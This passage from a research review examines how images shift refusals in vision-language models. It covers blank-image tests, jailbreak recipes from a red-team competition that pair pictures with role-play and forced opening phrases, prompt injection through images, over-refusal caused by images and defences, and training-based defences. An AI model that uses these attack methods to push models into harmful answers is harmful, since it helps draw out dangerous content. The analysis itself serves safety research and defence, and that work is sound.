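| Pixtral-12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

With the blank image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused five times as many borderline requests. Two other hosted models and Qwen3-VL-8B also became much stricter. Refusals of neutral requests hardly changed, except on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The image therefore mattered most for requests the models were already close to refusing.

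Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B showed no clear increase in refusals of harmless requests. The increases for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2-VL-7B were too small to be statistically reliable once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. Qwen2-VL-7B already refused 72 per cent of borderline requests without an image, so its rate had little room to rise.

Because each request appears in both conditions, the researchers could count the individual requests whose outcome changed. If $b$ requests changed from an answer to a refusal and $c$ changed the other way, the refusal rate over $n$ requests changed by $(b-c)/n$. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each changed request were equally likely to go either way:

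$$p = \min\!\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\,2^{-(b+c)}\right)$$

In one run on Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 requests changed to a refusal and none changed the other way. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 5 times in 10 billion. On InternVL3-8B, 13 changed to a refusal and 6 changed the other way, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 17 per cent of the time.

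The researchers chose Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because it showed the largest effect among five open models, so they repeated the measurement in case the first result was luck. Three separate runs gave increases of 32, 28 and 29 points. The original borderline requests turned out to cover only deception and harassment. On a new set of 300 borderline requests across ten topics, the increases were 52 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 on GPT-4o mini and 35 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first two were close to the original results, but Flash-Lite's original increase was only 23 points.

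### Why the effect on harmful requests has no fixed direction

A model that refuses more borderline requests might also refuse more harmful ones. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blank image cut the attack success rate from 18 per cent to zero. The rate fell by only 5 points on GPT-4o mini, which could be due to chance, and by only 6 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Qwen3-VL-8B answered so few of the harmful requests that there were almost no harmful answers for the image to prevent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues therefore tested the model on 100 requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, both in plain wording and disguised using three published methods.

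| Form of the request | Text alone | With the blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 17% | 7% |
| First disguise | 52% | 40% |
| Second disguise | 51% | 46% |
| Third disguise | 63% | 73% |

Only the falls for plain wording and the first disguise were statistically significant, although the rise for the third disguise came close. The same image on the same model may therefore help or hurt depending on the request's wording.

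The model initially refused ten of the plain requests but then gave the harmful content anyway. When the image was present, it no longer gave that content after refusing. Since these replies began with a refusal even without the image, the image must have affected what came after the opening.

On Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, the blank image instead raised the attack success rate, by 33 and 39 points respectively. On LLaVA, the replies to 39 requests became harmful, and no harmful reply became harmless. In one published example, the reply to the text alone began with a warning about the law before it answered, while the reply with the blank image began by announcing a detailed guide. An image can apparently change how a reply opens even when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular opening, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

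These results rule out the simple claim that images weaken refusals. The LLaVA-1.5-7B results strongly support that claim, but images strengthened refusals in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the blank image had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect also varied within one family: across three generations of similarly sized Qwen models, borderline refusals increased by 8 points, then 1, then 28.

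The two models on which the image weakened refusals both answered many harmful requests without an image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe them as weakly aligned, but two models are too few to establish that weak safety training causes the reversal. Testing whether a harmful picture weakens refusals therefore requires a blank-image condition on the same model. For example, if a picture raised Pixtral's attack success rate by 33 points, the picture's content might have had no effect.

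### Is caution about images reasonable?

Extra caution might make sense if people attach images to risky requests more often than to other requests. The researchers could not measure whether this happens, but they argue that a model responding to the presence of an image for this reason should respond equally to any uninformative image.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black image raised borderline refusals by 22 points compared with a white one of the same size. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a large white image raised them by 16 points compared with a small white one. GPT-4o mini was much more consistent, with a range of 8 points across all the colours, sizes and contents tested.

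A larger image also takes up more tokens, so the researchers checked whether a longer input could explain the result. They added neutral filler to the text sent to Qwen3-VL-8B, using about as many tokens as the largest image took up. The refusal rate was 54 per cent with or without the filler, and 86 per cent with the image.

A system message telling the model to ignore the image as an uninformative placeholder removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase on the three affected hosted models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the blank image alone had little effect, the message raised borderline refusals from 15 to 47 per cent.

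Further tests on that model used no image. A system message that only told it to respond to the text raised refusals from 14 to 24 per cent, and adding a sentence about ignoring any attached file raised them to 40 per cent. Harmless instructions can therefore make a model refuse more often, so tests of required openings need a neutral control, such as the "Hello!" that Wei and colleagues used.

The researchers also compared the cost of false refusals with the benefit of preventing harmful answers. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $\Delta_{\text{benign}}$ the increase in false refusals and $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$ the fall in harmful answers. The blank image does more good than harm only if one harmful answer is at least $k^\star$ times as bad as one false refusal:

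$$k^\star = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta_{\text{benign}}}{\Delta_{\text{harmful}}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase was 51 points and the fall was 18. If 1 per cent of requests are harmful, $k^\star$ is $99 \times 51/18$, or about 280. This calculation assumes that every harmless request is borderline. The image did not change Claude's refusals of neutral requests, so 280 would be far too high for a homework helper that mostly gets ordinary questions.

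Some of these differences could come from the judge if images changed the style of replies. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave similar results for the main comparisons, including a rise of 30 points instead of 33 on Pixtral-12B. A check against human labels indicated that judging error could not account for the largest effects, but might explain much of a 23-point effect. The experiment does not show what inside the models causes the change.

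### Eight image conditions on ten open models

A blank image tests the effect of an image simply being present, but most images people send have content. In their safety-neuron study, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared eight conditions on ten open-weight vision-language models: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture related to the request, and the request written in an image in three styles. They combined each condition with three kinds of typed text: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral sentence asking for the steps of whatever activity the image showed.

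The table gives refusal rates for six of the models. In the first five columns of figures, the user typed the harmful request. In the last column, the request appeared only as text in the image, next to the neutral sentence.

| Model | No image | Blank | Harmful picture | Ordinary photo | Typed and in image | In image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 90.9% | 82.6% | 78.8% |
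| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 94.2% | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% | 61.7% |

The other four models stayed within 5 points of their text-only rates in all these conditions. Eight of the ten models refused most often, or tied for most often, in the ordinary photograph condition out of the eight tested, so adding a picture again did not generally weaken refusals.

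The researchers kept only the 472 requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text. This selection favours high refusal rates in the no-image column, so small falls in the other columns are weak evidence that images made a difference. The rises on Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-31B are more convincing because they go against that bias. The results also provide little information about requests that models refuse only some of the time, where the blank image had its largest effects in the other study.

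Moving the request into the image lowered the refusal rate on eight of the ten models, by between 0.2 percentage points (Qwen3-VL-32B) and 17.5 (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking). The neutral sentence that replaced the typed request could account for some of this drop. All ten models still refused more than 60 per cent of requests written in an image, and five refused more than 90 per cent.

Models were less likely to refuse when the image depicted the harmful activity without any writing. With the same neutral sentence, refusal rates ranged from 10.4 to 93.4 per cent for pictures and from 61.7 to 100 per cent for written requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusals depend mainly on text, including text the model can extract from an image. Models may also refuse pictures less often because pictures are less specific. A photograph of someone chopping onions could accompany a request for a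 soup recipe, a knife-skills lesson or a stock description.

Images also made the models refuse harmless questions. The models refused these questions 0.9 to 6.1 per cent of the time without an image, 3.5 to 41.6 per cent with an unrelated harmful picture, and 10.6 to 59.9 per cent with an image containing an unrelated harmful request in writing. A model could therefore refuse to answer a customer's ordinary question because the customer uploaded a screenshot containing alarming text.

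The researchers then searched each model for the neurons, single numerical features inside the network, responsible for refusals, and found between 48 and 130 that affected refusals of typed requests. When they replaced those neurons' values with averages from harmless requests, refusals of typed harmful requests fell by an average of 43 points across the eight image conditions. A similar search using harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and replacing their values changed refusals of typed requests by about 1 point.

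Replacing the values of the text-related neurons lowered refusals by 20 points on average, even when the typed sentence was neutral and only the picture was harmful. This fits Foo and Lee's finding that refusals in audio models depend heavily on the language model. On the two Qwen3.5 models, however, replacing these values mostly removed standard refusal phrases from replies that the judge still counted as refusals.

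Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals fell by about 14 points when a harmful picture accompanied the typed request. In about half the replies that changed, a mention of the image came before compliance. Opening with a description of the picture instead of a refusal might make a refusal less likely in the same way as a forced opening does. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the picture reframes the request, but they did not test whether the opening words caused the drop in refusals.

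### Instructions written in images

An image can also contain the instruction to begin with a particular phrase. Whether this works depends partly on how readily a model follows instructions in images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models do so, using 21 pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as replying "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", or answering in French or German. They typed one instruction from each pair and wrote the other in an image, varying the order and which one was typed.

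All six models followed a single instruction almost every time, whether it was typed or in an image, so they could read the writing in the images. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, they followed the typed one more often. The ratio ranged from about 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6.

The researchers suggest this happens because developers train models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples, while images usually appear in training as something to describe or answer questions about. To test this explanation, they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material the model is processing for another person. The table shows how often the planted instruction succeeded before and after instruction tuning.

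| Model | Planted as text | Planted in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0.0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% |

Instruction tuning raised the text rate more than the image rate on every model, but this explains the gap between the two rates better on some models than on others. The gap grew by more than 60 points on Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B, and by only about 5 on the other two. On InternVL3.5-38B, the base model already had a gap of nearly 48 points.

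A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. The researchers took harmless typed instructions, turned them into images and trained three open-weight models to follow them. Instructions planted in images then succeeded 13 to 19 points more often, even though the training data contained no attacks. The gap may not last, because training models to work from screenshots might narrow it in the same way.

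Zhang, Baroian and colleagues argue that instruction-following and refusal, which are separate behaviours, are both weaker when the content arrives as an image. In the two-step calculation, writing the opening instruction in an image could lower $a$, the chance that the model produces the phrase, while writing the harmful request in an image could raise $c$, the chance that it answers afterwards. Moving both into the image at once would show only the combined effect.

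The test that set "HELLO" against "GOODBYE" may also underestimate how often a model would follow an opening instruction in an image, because a model can begin a soup recipe with a particular sentence and still provide the recipe. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that an opening requested inside an image can steer a model's reply. In those experiments the user's request was harmless and someone else controlled the image, so the results measure whether a model follows a third party's instructions, not whether an opening weakens a refusal.

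### Which roles researchers have combined with an instructed opening

| Role of the image | Controlled evidence on refusals | Combined with an instructed opening |
|---|---|---|
| Merely present | Blank-image comparison on 11 models; blank images, noise and ordinary photographs on ten | No |
| Carries the request | Harmful pictures and written requests on ten models | No |
| Carries the opening instruction | None | Yes, but with harmless requests from the user |

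Neither of the two refusal studies asked the model to begin its response with a particular phrase. Participants in the ATLAS Challenge 2025, a red-team competition described in *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), did combine images with instructed openings, but they designed their image-text pairs to succeed, not to show what each part contributed.

Measuring that contribution would take four versions of each request: the text alone, the text with an image, the text with an instructed opening, and the text with both. If $R$ is the attack success rate in each version, the extra effect of combining the two is

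$$I = (R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{opening}}) - (R_{\text{image}} - R_{\text{text}})$$

In an invented example, a model answers 4 per cent of harmful requests sent as plain text, 2 per cent with a blank image added, 20 per cent with a required opening phrase and 30 per cent with both. The image lowers the rate by 2 points without the required phrase and raises it by 10 points with it, so $I$ is 12 points. Someone who compared only the plain text with the combined version would find a rise of 26 points and could easily conclude that the image weakens refusals by itself.

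The same four versions would work for an image that carries the request, provided the typed version used the same words. The evaluator would also need to record whether each reply contained the required phrase, to separate the image's effect on $a$ from its effect on $c$.

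## Red-team results on multimodal models

The closest work to that four-way comparison is by the winning team in the ATLAS Challenge 2025, which removed parts of its entry and counted the successes that remained. However, every version it tested included a picture, so the counts cannot show what the picture contributed to the effect of the opening phrase.

### How the competition worked

*Pushing the Limits of Safety* describes a competition with two phases. In the first, 86 teams received 180 harmful requests in six categories and designed an image and a text prompt for each. The targets were Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, two open-weight models that the teams could run and inspect. The top 20 teams advanced to the second phase, which had 150 new, harder requests and a third target that the teams could not inspect. Several teams mention a 100-word limit on the text prompt.

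The teams submitted only images and text, so any required opening phrase in their entries was an instruction to the model, although one team called its version a prefill.

A judge model scored each reply 1 if it was harmful and matched the topic of the original request, and 0 otherwise. A team's score was its average attack success rate across the target models. The organisers acknowledge that relying on a single judge caused problems in borderline cases.

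### The winning entry with parts removed

The winning team put the harmful request in a picture. Its text prompt asked the model to analyse the picture, play a role, begin its reply with a particular sentence and meet a minimum length. In its own tests on 150 requests, the team used a Qwen2.5 model to score each reply from 0 to 5 for harm and for relevance, and counted a reply as a success only if both scores were above 3.

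The table shows the number of successes out of 150, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the counts.

| Text prompt | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither opening nor role-play (probable baseline) | 139 (87.3–95.9%) | 142 (89.8–97.3%) |
| Opening only | 146 (93.3–99.0%) | 142 (89.8–97.3%) |
| Role-play only | 144 (91.5–98.2%) | 144 (91.5–98.2%) |
| Opening and role-play | 150 (97.5–100%) | 148 (95.3–99.6%) |
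| Opening and role-play, different kind of picture | 138 (86.5–95.4%) | 146 (93.3–99.0%) |

These are Wilson intervals. For an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ requests, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 150 successes out of 150, the simpler textbook interval would have zero width, implying that the true rate is exactly 100 per cent. The Wilson interval extends down to 97.5 per cent.

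The first row comes from a separate test of the length instruction, which the team ran before it introduced the opening and the role-play. That order suggests that the prompt contained neither, but the team does not say so. Without this row, every condition would include at least one of the two, and the effect of the opening by itself could not be isolated.

If the row is a true baseline, the opening alone added seven successes on Qwen2-VL and none on InternVL2. The length instruction had a larger effect, raising the counts from 125 to 139 and from 126 to 142, respectively. The increase may have little to do with refusals, since a longer reply gives the judge more to score and the team describes the benefit as better replies. The team does not report how many replies were refusals or how many began with the required sentence.

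The opening the team submitted was written partly in character, so if the team used the same sentence in its tests, the "opening only" condition also included some role-play.

### How much the counts can show

Qwen2-VL complied with 139 of the 150 requests at baseline, leaving only 11 where a required opening could make a difference. The opening could therefore raise the compliance rate by at most 7.3 percentage points, so a small rise does not mean that it has a small effect in general. Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests could show a much larger rise because GPT-4 refused nearly all of the plain requests.

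The two-step calculation has the same problem. In this setting, $r$, the chance of an answer without the opening, was about 0.93. If $c$, the chance of an answer after the opening, was between 0.93 and 1, the overall rate would also be in that range, however often the model produced the opening. The counts therefore provide almost no information about $a$.

Checking whether intervals overlap is also a crude way to compare these conditions, because the team apparently used the same 150 requests each time. The exact McNemar test from the blank-image study is more suitable, but it requires data on which requests changed, and the team published only totals. For the seven extra successes on Qwen2-VL, the p-value could range from 0.016, if no request changed in the other direction, to 0.12, if all four requests that failed with the opening had succeeded without it.

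When the required opening was added to role-play, every request succeeded on Qwen2-VL, including the six that had failed with role-play alone. If the opening had no effect, the probability of all six changing in the same direction would be 0.031. Doubling this because the team tested two models gives 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. On InternVL2, the opening added four successes to role-play, and the corresponding probability is at least 0.125.

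The effect of the kind of picture is clearer. When the team kept the full text prompt and changed only the picture, Qwen2-VL's successes fell from 150 to 138. All 12 changes must have been in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. InternVL2 had only two fewer successes. On Qwen2-VL, the choice between the two kinds of picture mattered at least as much as whether the prompt asked for an opening. Both versions had a picture, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of having one.

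Attacks that require an opening phrase can still fail. Third-placed MR-CAS tested an opening-style prompt on the first phase's requests and got success rates of about 57 and 72 per cent on the two open models. Its complete entry averaged 81 per cent. MR-CAS and the winning team had different requests, pictures and judges, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to the wording of their openings.

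MR-CAS also reports that some requests in the first phase were not clearly harmful and a few were entirely benign. It rewrote some of them to make the harmful purpose more explicit. Any benign requests left in the set would raise the success rate in every condition, because answering them would count as a success even though there was nothing to refuse.

### Selection in competitions

A competition rewards the entries that work best, so its top scores show what skilled people can achieve after many attempts. In the second phase, the winner's official score was 93.56, the median of the 19 valid scores was 64.00, and the lowest was 17.11. All of these teams had already passed a first phase that eliminated most teams.

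The teams could also learn from their results. The second-placed team reports successive scores of 62.66, 80.44 and 89.33 for versions of its second-phase entry, which suggests that it could revise the entry after seeing each score. The winning team came 15th in the first phase, with 66.67, and attributes this to putting too many of its instructions in the picture. It moved some of them into the text for the second phase. Its improvement fits the evidence that models follow typed instructions more readily than instructions in images, but the requests and one of the targets also changed between the phases.

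Choosing the best of several versions raises the apparent success rate even when the versions are equally good. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on 150 requests, each version has a true success rate of 95 per cent, and the results are independent. On average, the best version would score about 98 per cent by luck alone. That three-point gain is as large as some of the differences in the winning team's table.

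A high score may also not carry over to new requests or models. The team that led the first phase with 96.95 scored 66.22 in the second. The winning team's own tests gave an average of 99.3 per cent on the two open models, several points above its official score, which corresponds to 421 successes out of 450. If the official judge had scored the open models as the team's judge did, the third model would have given 123 harmful replies out of 150, or 82 per cent. The leaderboard doesn't break scores down by model, so a stricter official judge could also explain the difference.

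Some competitions select for successful attacks even more strongly than ATLAS, which scored every team on a fixed set of requests. In Gray Swan's *multimodal jailbreaks* challenge, which also requires both visual and text inputs, participants can interact with the model as many times as they like and are asked to submit an attempt once it has produced a harmful output. Calculating a success rate from these submissions would require knowing how many attempts failed.

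None of these scores estimates how a model behaves when an ordinary user attaches a picture and asks for a particular opening. In the blank-image study, Qwen2-VL-7B answered only 2 per cent of plain harmful requests, with or without the image. The winning team's rates were higher, at 93 to 100 per cent in most tests, because of the work that went into its entry and because the requests and the judge were different.

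Both open targets are also old, and later versions have replaced them, though this may matter less than it seems. The fourth-placed team also tested the next generation, using a method that did not rely on a required opening. Its success rate was 88.6 per cent on Qwen2-VL and 87.1 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL, and 89.9 per cent on InternVL2 and 88.8 per cent on InternVL3. Nobody in the competition reported the same comparison for an instructed opening.

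### One set of prompts on eight releases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a study by researchers at the data company Appen, avoids some of this selection. They sent the same 726 prompts to eight multimodal models and kept every reply, whether or not the attack had worked. Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote the prompts. Half the prompts were text only, and half included an image. The first four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and their results had already appeared in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025). The other four were later releases from the same developers.

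Human annotators rated the replies from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). They also marked default refusals (generic replies that declined to engage with the request). The last column below is calculated from the published ratings.

| Model | Default refusals | Attack success, text only | Attack success, with image | Rated moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 30% | 9% | 15.2% |
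| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26% | 27% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 12% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 20% | 19% | 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 63% | 61% | 53.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 60% | 50% | 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 31% | 47% | 30.9% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 33% | 35% | 26.9% |

The success rates come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives much lower figures for GPT-4o, but the appendix figures are close to those Van Doren and Ford originally reported.

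The overall success rates are within two percentage points of the share of ratings above 1, so even a "mildly harmful" rating seems to have counted as a success. One of Ford and colleagues' main findings is that attack success rose from 19 per cent on GPT-4o to 27 per cent on GPT-5, but if only ratings of 3 or higher count, it fell from 15.2 to 12.7 per cent. Attack success rose from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 under either cutoff.

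In a statistical model of default refusals, the strongest predictors were the chat model tested, whether the prompt included an image and the type of harm involved. Attack strategy had a smaller effect. In the raw figures, more than 60 per cent of GPT-4o's replies were labelled default refusals, compared with almost none of GPT-5's. The paper's text says that Claude models refused most often, but its table shows higher rates for GPT-4o and both Qwen models.

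In 73 per cent of the ratings for GPT-5, annotators judged the reply harmless but not a default refusal, so its low figure does not mean that it complied with nearly everything.

Adding an image did not consistently raise or lower the refusal rate here either. The estimated probability of a default refusal from GPT-4o was 83 per cent with an image and 40 per cent without one. For Qwen VL Plus it was 9 per cent with an image and 23 per cent without. These differences cannot be attributed to the image alone, because the red teamers often had to reword the text-only version to describe what the picture showed.

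### What the study can say about openings

The study counted forced openings under "response priming", which covered 78 of the 726 prompts, and did not code them separately. In response priming, the red teamer gave the model an example of how to respond, either an opening line or a few turns of dialogue. Both worked examples in the red teamers' instructions asked for fixed wording at the start of the answer or of each item in it, so instructed openings may account for many of the 78, but the paper does not give a number.

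Response priming had no statistically significant effect on default refusals ($p = 0.628$), but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect was small. The odds of a default refusal were 1.26 times as high with priming as with prompts that added noise or distractions. The 95 per cent interval ran from about 0.5 to 3.1, so priming could have halved the odds or tripled them. Individual prompts also varied a great deal, and the 78 prompts represent only about 39 separate ideas, because each prompt with an image had a text-only partner that used the same strategy.

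A further limitation is that every prompt in the study used an attack strategy, so there were no plain requests to compare with priming. If priming and distraction had weakened refusals equally, the analysis would have found no difference between them.

The estimated success rates have the same limits. Ford and colleagues estimate that the average prompt has a 22 per cent chance of drawing a harmful reply with response priming, 32 per cent with role-play and 13 per cent with noise or distractions. The interval for priming runs from about 9 to 44 per cent, and they note that the calculation behind these estimates did not fully converge.

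The researchers also accessed all eight models through their developers' services and didn't know what filters, if any, were applied, so the results are a weaker guide to open-weight models that people run themselves. Someone with the full set of prompts could separate the requested openings from the example dialogues and reanalyse the existing ratings. To measure the effect of the openings, they would also need to send the same requests and pictures without the opening instruction.

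## Tests of defences

Developers can try to protect a model through its training, the software that generates its replies, or the prompt. Most published defences target jailbreaks in general. Some of the tests include a prefilled or instructed opening, but for several defences the effect of such an opening can only be inferred.

### Training a model to return to a refusal

In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed, as a defence, training models on replies that begin with harmful content and then switch to a refusal. Each "safety recovery example" consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training text contains the first $k$ tokens of $h$, followed directly by $r$. If recipes were forbidden, an example might read "Chop one onion and I cannot help with that." Ordinary safety training rarely includes such text.

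Llama-2's developers had not published their safety training pipeline, so Qi and colleagues trained the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat further instead of starting again. They minimised

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the start of a harmful answer. The second discourages changes to the model's behaviour on harmless requests, where $x'$ is an ordinary instruction and $y'$ is the original model's answer to it. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. $k$ was zero half the time, so that training also included ordinary refusals, and a random number from 1 to 100 the rest of the time.

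| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

In the two-step calculation, this training lowers $c$, the chance of an answer once the opening is in place. Extra safety data alone probably does not explain the improvement, because when Lyu and colleagues trained the same model further on ordinary refusals, it still gave a harmful answer about three-quarters of the time after 25 prefilled tokens.

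The protection was weaker against text that attackers optimise to make an agreeable opening likely. This text stays in the prompt while the model writes its reply, so it may keep influencing the model after the opening. An instruction to begin with a certain phrase also stays in the prompt, but Qi and colleagues did not report testing one. Their prefills, like the beginnings used in training, were pieces of real harmful answers, so the results may not apply to a fixed phrase such as "Certainly, here is the list".

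Ordinary answers became only slightly worse. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. AlpacaEval does not focus on harmless requests that sound harmful, so it is a poor measure of over-refusal.

Qi and colleagues also tried to protect the first few tokens when someone else trains the model later. Their method multiplies the training signal at each position by

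$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strictly the method protects position $t$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes a token more likely than the original model did. The researchers used $\beta_t = 0.5$ for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, its weight is therefore about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 later in the reply.

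One attack in this test trained the model to see itself as completely obedient and begin its answers agreeably, in effect building the forced opening into its parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data raised the attack success rate from zero to 79.5 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 83.6 per cent on Gemma-1.1-7B. With the defence's weights, the rates were 8.1 and 9.1 per cent. On harmless data, the protected models usually learned their new tasks about as well as the unprotected ones, although Llama scored 37.4 per cent in school mathematics with the defence and 41.7 per cent without it.

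### Safety checks during pretraining

Recovery training comes after a model has learned to continue almost any text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues instead added safety checks to the pretraining text. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each passage as safe or unsafe. They inserted each label after its passage and followed every "unsafe" label with an end-of-text marker. The model learned to label its own writing at regular intervals and to stop after an "unsafe" label. Fine-tuning replies followed the same format, with an additional label for the user's request at the start.

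This method worked well against prefilled openings. After a 20-character prefill, the judge rated 64.2 per cent of the ordinary model's replies as harmful, compared with 7.5 per cent for the model with safety checks. The fine-tuning data for both models seems to have included recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. If so, recovery examples may protect much less when mixed into a large general dataset than when used in a separate round of training. The ordinary model's small size, 1.7 billion parameters, could also have contributed to its high rate of harmful replies.

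Pretraining with the checks, rather than adding them only during fine-tuning, raised the share of unsafe replies that the model recognised from 80.4 to 91.2 per cent. False alarms also increased slightly, with safe replies rising from 2 to about 5 per cent of those flagged. Since the model stops after an "unsafe" verdict, a false alarm could cut off a harmless answer.

A second experiment used much smaller models and an invented world of drugs and their effects. The models had to explain what a drug does but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. Every model refused when asked directly for such a drug. The researchers then tried prefilling the response with each of two short openings, one of which imitated the model's own "safe" verdict, and recorded the higher of the two success rates.

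| Pretraining data | Success with prefilled opening | Accuracy on legitimate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of how to cause harm removed | 30.6% | 73.5% |
| Every mention of a harmful effect removed | near zero | 53.9% |
| First filter plus regular safety checks | 7.6% | 75.0% |

Removing the explicit instructions was not enough because the model could infer them from the side effects it had learned about. Removing the information about side effects as well prevented this, but also removed knowledge that a patient might need.

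### Deciding before the reply begins

*ShallowDefend* uses the start of the reply for an explicit safety decision. The model first assesses the user's intent, then writes "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. Its developers trained the model by reinforcement learning on conversations already known to be harmful or harmless. The reward depended on whether the decision in the last turn was correct and whether a reply followed it, so this version of the training needed no judge model.

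The tests used conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. The table shows results before and after training for two open-weight models.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies not judged safe | 40.1% → 9.6% | 53.9% → 6.6% |
| False refusals on XSTest | 10.0% → 20.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% |
| False refusals on XSB | 30.0% → 54.4% | 15.6% → 56.8% |
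| Average score on six ability tests | 66.3 → 66.8 | 65.0 → 64.6 |

General ability hardly changed, but false refusals rose sharply on both sets of harmless questions. The harmless half of the training data consisted of ordinary conversations, so the models may have been trained on too few questions that mention danger for a legitimate reason, such as a cook asking which beans are poisonous when raw.

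An instructed opening phrase should have less effect under this format, because the model writes its assessment and decision before the phrase. The attackers only sent messages, so the tests did not cover prefilled openings. In a separate check, forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training. The reply therefore depends heavily on the recorded decision, which could become a weak point if someone else can write it.

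### Delayed safety awareness and the Safety Reminder

Tang and colleagues first recorded where refusal language appeared when two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, replied to harmful requests placed in images. The longer the replies they allowed, the closer to the end the refusals appeared. They call it "delayed safety awareness" when a model starts a harmful answer and refuses only later. They suggest this happens because the model tends to continue in the direction it has started, and because some of the image's meaning becomes available to its safety training only once the model has put it into words.

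The position of a refusal in a reply cannot show when the model first represents the request as harmful. In text-only models, Kwon's classifier could identify harmful requests before the reply began, even when the model then answered. A model may therefore detect the danger early but respond to it late. Risky instructions in ordinary text also commonly end with a warning.

The Safety Reminder tries to make this reaction happen earlier without changing the model's parameters. It uses four learned vectors that occupy positions in the sequence, as token embeddings do, but do not correspond to any words.

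1. After every 16 tokens of the reply, the software temporarily adds the four vectors and reads the model's final-layer activation at the last one.
2. A simple classifier uses this activation to estimate the probability that the reply is harmful.
3. If the probability is above 0.9, the vectors stay in the text and the model continues from them. Otherwise the reply goes on as if nothing had happened.

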